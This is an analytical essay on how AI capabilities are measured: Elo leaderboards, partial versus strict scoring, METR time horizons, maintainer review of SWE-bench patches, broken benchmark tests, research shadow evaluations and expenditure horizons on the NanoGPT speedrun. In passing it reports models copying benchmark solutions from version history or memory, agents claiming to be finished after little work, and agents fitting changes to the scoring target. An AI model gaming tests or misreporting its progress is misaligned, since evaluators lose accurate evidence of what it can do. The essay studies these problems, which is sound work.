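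Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with a score of 1866, and the next two models, from different developers, are 9 and 10 points behind. Artificial Analysis fixes the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 266 points means that Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model, and a lead of 9 points means 51%. These scores compare models only with each other, so they don't measure how often Opus 5.5 would beat a human professional such as an accountant. Scores like these can keep rising for years without showing whether the best model has passed the human standard, or by how much.

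The ratings show that the order of models depends on the field. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on its index of coding agents. On the previous version of the GDPval ranking, the same model was about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to winning about 44% of comparisons between the two. Anyone who inferred general progress from the coding index would have wrongly expected the newer model to do better at office work.

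Astra may be less able than the other models, but it may also have scored lower because it stopped sooner. It took 24 turns per task on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and Claude Opus 5 took 60. As with AISI's token limit, the score depends on both what a model can do and how much work it does before submitting a result.

### Partial credit

Scores on the same benchmark can be just as misleading to compare. Published scores on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, include 72.6% and 20.6%. The higher score includes partial credit for partly completed tasks, while the lower one counts only tasks completed in full. Because the scoring methods differ as well as the models, the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much better one model is.

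A single model could earn both scores. Suppose every task has five parts, and the model gets each part right 72.6% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial-credit score is 72.6%, but its chance of getting all five parts right is 0.726 to the fifth power, or 20%. If the model instead got every part right on some tasks and no parts right on the rest, both scores would be 72.6%. Converting one score into the other therefore requires knowing how the failures are spread across tasks.

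Partial credit is useful to developers because it registers progress before a model can finish any task. It is usually the wrong measure for someone who wants to hand over a whole job, since a hotel booking that is four-fifths complete doesn't reserve a room. But the strict score gives a report with one wrong date the same mark as a blank page. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. Many of the other 69% may have been close to usable.

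The two kinds of scoring also produce different trends, and strict scoring can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough. In the five-part example, raising the success rate on each part from 72.6% to 90% raises the partial score by 17 points and the strict score by 39, from 20% to 59%.

### Which jobs the benchmarks leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are unusual in aiming to cover the wider economy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, with all 1,016 occupations in a US government database. They had a language model assign a sample of the tasks to fields of work and to skills. Two people also checked 90 of these tasks, and agreement was about 90%.

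Tasks from the computer and mathematical field dominate the benchmarks, although it employs only 7.6% of American workers. The neglect of other fields isn't simply a matter of their being physical:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Their tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. When Wang and colleagues weight each occupation's employment by how much a skill matters in it, these two account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Almost no tasks involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, saying that designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. METR favoured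 software for the same reason.

They also calculated how much of their classification each benchmark covers. GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, with 47.8% of the field categories and 58.5% of the skill categories. SWE-Lancer covers 8.7% and 12.2%. The nine Remote Labor Index projects in their data cover 21.7% and 17.1%, which is quite a lot for nine projects, but little can be inferred from them about the other 231.

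Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills. These totals can overstate breadth because a single task is enough to cover a category. A benchmark with one legal question and a thousand programming problems would cover both fields, but its average score would depend almost entirely on programming. Most tasks are also narrow, with only 8.5% drawing on more than three fields.

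Broad coverage therefore doesn't make an average score representative. To estimate how well a model would do across the economy, designers would have to weight each field by its share of employment or wages. These weightings give different results because management's share of wages is much larger than its share of employment. The weighted score would also be very noisy, because there are so few tasks in law or management and a large weight would magnify anything odd about them.

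### Failing at ten-minute jobs

In 2025, when the best software horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. It answered that AI can have a long horizon in software and still fail at everyday tasks of ten minutes or less, because horizons differ between fields, succeeding half the time is not good enough, and real tasks depend on context that the AI lacks.

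There was good evidence for the first reason. On the original OSWorld, people completed about 73% of the tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best system completed 42.5%. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, METR's curve predicts 95% success on two-minute software tasks. Chess is an example in the other direction. Epoch cites a speculative calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days, even though they could only play chess.

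Epoch also expected OSWorld to be nearly saturated, with scores above 85%, by the end of 2025. The best scores by then were only about 70%, but that was almost as high as the human score. A very large gap between fields can therefore close within a year, at least on a public benchmark that developers are trying to beat. OSWorld was a fair example when Epoch chose it, but it no longer supports the claim that agents fail at two-minute screen tasks.

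Reliability explains less than Epoch suggests. Requiring 99% success cuts a one-hour horizon to under a minute, but on METR's curve a model with a one-hour horizon still has about an 82% chance of completing a ten-minute task. That failure rate could explain why people check the emails an AI writes, but hardly why they don't use it to write them. With a 16-hour horizon, the chance would be about 98%. Neither percentage is precise, because Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of this length. Still, the reliability argument is now much weaker for ten-minute tasks, at least in software.

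Missing context is the explanation that holds up best. Epoch's author went through emails he had received and asked what would have stopped an AI from answering them. The AI would have lacked information that better writing could not replace: whether he wanted the job on offer, what he had discussed with a colleague in person, and how his organisation worked internally.

However, such an email takes ten minutes only for the person who had the conversation. METR times people who start without that kind of context, and by that standard the email is a much longer task, or one that nobody could do with the material supplied. These everyday failures are therefore not evidence against METR's number, but they are evidence that it covers less of working life than people assume when they read "one hour" as an hour of their own job.

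Missing context explains only part of agents' difficulty with unfamiliar work. GDPval's tasks take professionals hours and come with background material, and the best models perform comparably to the professionals. GDPval also found that giving models more context improved their results. But agents in the Remote Labor Index received the client's brief and files too, and in 2025 they failed on more than 97% of the projects.

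## Automatic scoring against expert review

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ in both their tasks and how people judge the work, so comparing their scores can't show how much the judging method matters. Measuring that requires scoring the same work in two ways, as METR did in August 2025 with code an agent had written for two open-source projects.

### Code that worked but needed repairs

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of 8 million lines, and hypothesis, a Python library of 100,000 lines. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and METR scored its work with tests it had not seen, written by the person who had originally solved the issue. The agent passed in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

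METR's staff then read one run for each of 15 issues and judged that none had produced code the project could merge (add to its main version) without substantial further work.

| Defect | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
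| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Defects outside the core functionality were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed. One solution, a function that splits text without breaking up emoji, worked as the human version did. But the agent had ignored an existing function that did part of the job, and its tests, documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

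The contrast between 38% and zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because 11 of the 15 runs had already failed the tests. Only the other four could have shown that code can pass the tests and still be unfit to merge. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were fit to merge, METR would have had about a 6% chance of finding none among four.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how much work the code still needed. METR estimated that the passing runs needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole job. Starting from the agent's code might have saved up to two thirds of that time, minus the time spent reading the code. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original solutions.

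Most of the shortfall in the study appeared only when METR switched from automatic tests to expert review. When scored by tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on real issues as on METR's own suite. The model had a horizon of about an hour, and with a slope of 0.6 the curve predicts 44% success on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% that METR measured. The model may even have done better than the curve predicts, since the maintainers knew the code and contractors would have needed longer for the same tasks.

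### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March on SWE-bench Verified, this time with active maintainers as the judges. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 patches that the projects had merged when human developers originally fixed the same kind of issues, and did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI.

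The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To adjust for this, METR divides every model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The raw figures can be calculated from the number of patches reviewed. The models passed the tests on about 56% of issues, but maintainers would have merged their patches on only about 21%. Maintainers would therefore have accepted about 38% of the models' test-passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches.

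The 68% itself shows how noisy expert review is. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their refusals must have concerned finishing touches. Without the adjustment, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments would have been 35 points instead of 24, and readers would have blamed the models for the extra 11 points, which reflect disagreement among humans.

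Many of the rejections were for poor code quality. Others were for patches that broke something else or didn't solve the problem, which better tests could have caught. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. METR also made review easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common defect among the passing runs in the 2025 study.

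METR then converted both sets of marks into time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference is 2.6 doublings, or 11 to 19 months of progress, depending on whether horizons double every four or seven months. The order of the models also changes. GPT-5 is second best by the tests, but by the maintainers' verdicts it is level with a model released more than a year earlier, because its code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'.

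These horizons are rough. SWE-bench covers a narrow range of task lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to find the 50% point. The second column also seems to use the maintainers' raw decisions. If so, a model needs to do 74% as well as the human developers to reach 50%, and the horizons in that column are too low. METR is confident that tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but not about the size of any difference in doubling time, which has a confidence interval of −158 to +2 months.

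### Tests that reject correct answers

METR's maintainers mostly saw patches that had passed the tests, so the study could mainly catch scoring errors that favoured the models. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, looked for errors that counted against them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

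They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one issue is a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the instructions didn't include. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy originally addressed three issues, and the benchmark's instructions described only one of them while the tests covered all three.

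The faulty problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%, reasoning that the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes maintainers had merged. But even when a merged fix is good, its tests may reject a different good fix.

If a model could not pass any of these unfair problems honestly, its highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this apparent plateau may have occurred because few fair problems were left to solve. Some models also passed unfair problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI also got every leading model it checked to reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory.

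METR's own check and OpenAI's audit measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they would have merged a patch for only one of those issues. But a patch can work correctly and still be too badly written to merge, and OpenAI deliberately picked the problems where faults were most likely. None of OpenAI's worked examples comes from the three projects METR studied. Estimating how often the tests are too strict would require a random sample of failed patches from all 12 projects.

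OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

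This time the auditors also looked for tests that are too lenient, and the engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The latter score is about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes (56 by the agents' count) must have been on broken tasks. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and memorised solutions would explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

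The errors from strict and lenient tests don't reliably cancel out. Strict tests mainly lower the scores of strong models, while lenient tests raise the score of any model that can produce something close to a solution. The net error therefore changes as models improve, so part of the measured trend comes from the scorer.

### What a program can't mark

Automatic scoring also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. SWE-bench could use only issues whose human fix came with tests. METR selected its 18 issues in the same way and acknowledges that they may be unusually well defined as a result. In a passage from its 2025 paper that Witkin quotes, METR says that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgements.

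Repairing a scorer can narrow the task further. The easiest way to make the type-hint problem fair is to put the name `get_annotation` in the instructions. A correct solution would then pass, but the agent would no longer have to decide how to organise that part of the code, which is part of a programmer's job. The alternative is to write tests that accept every reasonable design, but for many jobs nobody can list those designs in advance.

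Research is an extreme case, because choosing what to measure is part of the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a method that needs no scoring program, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from a NeurIPS 2026 submission that was not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the paper to review the agent's result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

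They ran it on two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a table no longer resembles the data a model can handle. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for graphics processors. The authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They rented and debugged processors, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote code that reproduced every result in the papers. A program that checked only these things would have scored them highly.

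The two agents failed at deciding what to do next. The agent working on tabular data tried six approaches on small or artificial data sets and dropped all of them within 14 hours. It spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

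To find out whether the software had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found better data but otherwise had similar problems, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

The study covered only two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. But they recorded predictions from 12 collaborators beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic.

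Conference reviewing is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This noise matters less for papers with scores of 1 and 2 than for borderline ones, and both papers also broke the page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. The result is decent evidence about two models from mid-2026, but not about their successors.

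AI reviewers might eventually offer some of an expert's judgement at the low cost of a program. In this study, they noticed many of the same faults as the human experts but mostly returned a "weak reject", while the experts were much harsher. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

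### Training on whatever a program can mark

In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa warns that companies can train on anything a program can grade, which is a reason to expect the bias to run in one direction. They do this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely next time. Even if companies never see METR's tasks, they can build thousands like them, so models should become better at work a program can grade than at work in general.

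A merge rate below the pass rate doesn't confirm that training makes AI code better at passing tests than at meeting other standards, because a patch has to do more to be mergeable than to pass tests. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, so the merge rate could not have exceeded the pass rate. A better check is to compare AI and human patches that passed. Maintainers accepted about 38% of the AI patches and 68% of the human ones. But the human authors had usually revised their patches after review, and the tests had been written with their code in mind, so training is only one possible cause of the gap.

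Kwa's argument also suggests that the gap should widen as companies do more of this training. METR found that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best at their release are included. The gap narrowed on scikit-learn issues.

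The gap between the pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate would widen as more patches passed, even if the quality of passing patches never changed. The models' pass rate rose from about 32% to 66% in 15 months. If maintainers had always accepted 56% of passing patches on the adjusted scale, the gap would have grown from 14 points to 29, or about 12 points a year. That is slightly more than METR measured, so I see no sign in these figures that test-passing code was getting worse in other ways. METR saw code quality improve between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

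The formatting results in the 2025 table are harder to reconcile with the argument. Formatting is about the easiest thing for a program to check, and METR had told the agent to run the projects' formatting checks, yet three of the four passing runs had formatting or typing errors. Companies clearly don't reward everything that a program could check. If developers just hadn't rewarded tidy code, they could start to, and some of the gap might close quickly.

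The research experiments fit Kwa's prediction, since the agents did well on work that a program could check and badly on the rest. But the agents would probably have failed anyway because the tasks were so long. The original researchers spent months on their papers, far longer than any task on which an agent with Opus 4.8's abilities had a measured record of success. Separating the two explanations would require testing agents on short tasks that need judgement and long tasks that don't.

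The evidence supports Kwa's warning that gradable tasks overstate models' level of ability, but it doesn't show that training causes the overstatement or that the overstatement is growing. Whether it is growing matters most for forecasts. If companies learn to use AI judges as training rewards for work that ordinary programs can't grade, the boundary Kwa describes will move. Models might then catch up on that work, or they might just learn to produce work that the judges score highly.

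### Timing people with and without AI

Another way to avoid relying on an automatic scorer is to measure how long people take to finish the job with AI help, including the time they spend checking and repairing the AI's work. Kwa notes that calculating the speed-up from a time horizon requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and doing the rest by hand.

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR suspected that automatic scoring helped explain how a model with a one-hour horizon could slow people down on tasks of about that length, so it took the 18 issues for its August study from this trial.

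The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and is no longer current. METR (2025) also considered "AI slows down developers" a less robust lesson than the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. The confidence intervals, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, both include zero.

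METR considers even these figures unreliable because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

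Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If he submits only the two-hour tasks, the trial will show no speed-up. If he submits all ten, AI cuts his total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. METR thinks the real bias is limited because it affects a minority of developers and tasks, but the missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most.

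Other problems affected the measured times. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, so measuring time doesn't fully avoid the question of what counts as done. METR believes that developers were getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

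Later figures are far larger and come from weaker methods. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that in November 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR collected those estimates through informal polls and interviews, though its first trial had found such self-assessments unreliable. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate relies on benchmark scores, so it applies, as Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, "at least on the kinds of tasks that we can easily measure".

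## METR's second suite and its tests of judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on work that is harder to measure. Kinniment and colleagues tested recent public models on TH2, a suite built after the best models became too capable for TH1.1, whose longest task takes a person 30 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement, and they did much worse than the time horizons suggest.

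### Longer tasks, estimated lengths

The reported doubling time on TH1.1 and TH2 combined is about 3.6 months, a rate at which the horizon grows tenfold in a year. This is between the two doubling times METR measured on TH1.1 alone in January, about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. So the exponential trend held when METR added much longer tasks, though it might have broken if models could do a day's work but not a week's.

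The reliability of the 3.6-month figure depends on how accurate the new tasks' lengths are. Many of these lengths are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. Even for TH1.1, METR had few long tasks it could use to check its estimates.

A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 3.3 doublings in a year. If the estimates for the tasks that only the newest models can do were all twice as long as they should be, one of those doublings would come from the error, and the remaining 2.3 would give a doubling time of 5.1 months.

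The opposite error could occur if METR uses more skilled people for harder tasks. They would finish faster than the people who did the easy tasks would, so the longest tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow. In a reanalysis published nine days after METR's update, ErnestScribbler calls this the only bias that could change the doubling time and that outsiders can't test without more data from METR. Including the ordinary uncertainty in human times had a smaller effect, widening the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

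The kind of task matters as well as its length. In the combined data, most of the short tasks are clean tasks from TH1.1, and the more open-ended tasks are new. If models find open-ended work harder than clean work of the same length, adding the new tasks lowers the newest models' results more than the older models', and the measured trend is slower than it would be on clean tasks alone. Agents reportedly also did somewhat worse on costlier tasks, which would have the same effect if the costliest tasks are also the longest. A doubling time of 3.6 months could therefore be too short or too long. The error in the estimated task lengths is the most worrying because nobody knows its direction.

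Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October that METR's horizons be read together with diagnostic plots, particularly once a suite grows to include longer tasks. The most useful one plots human time against difficulty for AI and would show any flat stretch among the long tasks like the one they had found between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's update has an appendix of such diagnostics and a separate section of robustness checks. In the new range, a 100-hour task may not be harder than a 50-hour one by as much as a 10-hour task is harder than a 5-hour one. A long project can consist of many moderately hard steps, and an agent that can keep track of its work for 50 hours might manage 100 with little extra ability.

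### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

Reinforcement learning has improved models at coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to work that has no clear measure of success or whose results take a long time to judge, like deciding what to research next. AI research includes plenty of this work, so METR added tasks meant to test it.

In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, while other accounts describe some as borderline-useful. The two versions are similar, since the staff would probably not have used a borderline design as it stood, but the difference affects what to expect from later models. If the best designs were already borderline, a slightly better model could produce a few that METR would adopt.

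This is about as direct a test of research ability as METR could run. The people scoring the designs would also use them, and designing evaluations is a real part of AI research, one that METR itself has struggled with. A good design has to be hard to cheat on, cost little enough to run, and measure something that matters, and no program can check that last requirement.

The test also has very few judges, all from METR. METR has its own views about what makes an evaluation worth running, and a design it would never use might suit a company that wants to test customer service agents. If the judges knew which designs came from a model, that may also have affected their scores. The measurement would be much better if graders from several laboratories scored a mix of human and AI proposals without knowing which was which.

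The human proposals are the most important part of that improvement. In METR's study of code review, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches too, and evaluation design surely also fails sometimes, since METR had to repair or remove many of its original tasks for TH1.1. Zero useful designs from a model would be only a mildly bad result if METR's staff rejected nine tenths of one another's first ideas, but a very bad one if they accepted half.

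Testing only a few designs also leaves a model's success rate uncertain. If none of 10 designs is useful, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% limit. If none of 50 is useful, the limit is 6%. These limits assume that the designs are independent, but designs from one model tend to repeat the same few ideas, so the real limits are higher.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. This tests a different part of judgement, because the model only has to tell good reasoning from bad, not produce its own. Researchers do the same when they decide which proposal deserves a month of work, usually before any experiment can settle the matter. Philosophy is a reasonable test of this skill because a model can't run code to check whether an argument is sound.

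It is hard to decide what counts as a correct score, because people who are good at philosophy disagree about which arguments are good. If the standard is what other people think, a model can lose marks for an unusual opinion as well as for a bad one, and a human grader has an advantage from sharing the other graders' education and tastes. A model that can't predict which arguments thoughtful people find convincing is probably a poor choice for reviewing research, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model reasons badly.

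The scoring task is also cheaper to repeat than the design task. Once people have rated a set of arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs, so METR can test each new model at almost no cost. A developer could also train a model on the same ratings, but higher scores would then be weaker evidence of better judgement.

### What a failure on judgement says about the trend

Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the shadow evaluations in which agents wrote two poor research papers, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said understanding this properly would take much more work. His study and METR's used different tasks and judges, but in both, agents fell short on the parts that no program could mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same week, also found that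 agents' success at research depended heavily on the kind of work. Each of these results is small, but their agreement is better evidence than any one of them alone.

None of this evidence shows whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding. A test can't measure improvement if every model fails it or every model passes it. If METR's staff found no useful designs from a model released in 2025 or from one released in 2026, the later model's designs might still have improved from hopeless to nearly good enough. To detect that, METR would need graded scores, such as how many hours a researcher would have to work on each design before METR could use it. The philosophical scoring task should be better at detecting gradual improvement, since a model can move closer to human performance without reaching it.

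Weak judgement also doesn't rule out a large acceleration of AI research. A researcher might spend 20% of her time deciding what to do and 80% doing it. If AI cuts the second part to a tenth and doesn't help with the first, her work takes 28% as long as before, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Even if AI did the second part instantly, the speed-up would be five times. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier is therefore compatible with models that can't design a useful evaluation. The failures on judgement are better evidence against AI running a research programme alone, because no human would be deciding what to do.

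### Measuring agents in money

Open-ended work can still have a score. For example, nobody can list in advance all the ways to make a program faster, but the result can be timed. For work like this, METR (2026) proposed in July replacing the pass mark with a comparison of what people and agents achieve for the same money.

The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress on a problem. Agents usually get more done than people for a small budget and less for a large one. If *s*(*x*) is the percentage improvement an agent has found after spending *x* dollars, and a person needs *c* dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the amount *x* at which

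$$s(x) = \frac{x}{c}$$

For example, suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, because that is where a person catches up. Someone who used the agent for the first 1% and then switched to people would save $2,000. METR calls this the cost saving. It is closer to the agent's economic value, but METR finds it harder to estimate.

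METR uses a model of apple-picking to explain why someone would stop at a 1% improvement instead of running the agent again for another $500. In the model, the apples within the agent's reach are the kinds of improvement it can find. Once it has picked those, running it again mostly turns up the same ones. Agents therefore look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, so the measured horizon could fall as a field starts using agents widely.

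The method has two advantages over a time horizon. Its continuous score contains more information than a pass or a fail, so evaluators need fewer runs to tell two models apart. It also makes the budget part of the measurement, whereas time horizons don't fully specify how many tokens or experiments an agent may use. That omission matters a lot if the agent is still improving when it has cost as much as a person, but hardly at all if it stopped improving long before. In a note three days later, METR (2026) argued that a raw score is good enough only when extra spending barely changes it.

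### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The contest is tiny in scale compared with the training of a commercial model, but it has produced at least one technique, the Muon optimizer, that developers have since adopted widely.

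To find out how much work progress takes, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, which gave 10 hours for each 1% for recent records. Claude had underestimated the hours for the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

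The total cost provides a rough check. METR estimates that the human effort since the nineteenth record cost about $200,000, and training time fell by 57% over that period. That reduction equals 84 successive cuts of 1%, at about $2,400 each.

METR then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each to beat the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent worked for up to five days with 32 processors. Its software prompted it to continue, because agents often report that they have finished when they have done little work.

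GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had an expenditure horizon of zero. Their logs showed progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their final programs. Training times vary by chance, and an agent that tries many versions keeps the one with the luckiest result. If an agent tests 100 useless changes and the random error is 0.1%, the best of them will typically seem about 0.25% faster. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

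The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a program about 1.5% faster than the record. GPT-5.5 came next, with a program about 1% faster and a horizon of $2,300. A human contributor typically achieves a speedup of that size with one or two records. METR concludes that agents working alone had so far done very little to advance the speedrun. Both models now have successors, so the result describes agents as of mid-2026.

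Although the task had a clean numerical score, it still took an expert to judge which improvements were worth having. The contest's maintainer reviewed ten changes by the two best models and would have merged seven. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by studying the timings in its own training logs. He rejected changes that were fitted too closely to the target, such as stopping training as soon as accuracy first reached the required level. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful on other models. GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 versions, most of them small variations on a few settings. Without the rejected changes, Opus 4.8's speed-up is about 60% as large and GPT-5.5's is about half as large.

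### How good is the $2,500?

The estimate of human time is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from two people's memories and a language model's guesses, which often disagree. For one record, the contributor remembered spending 40 hours on reading and experiments, while the model estimated 7 hours from the small patch that resulted.

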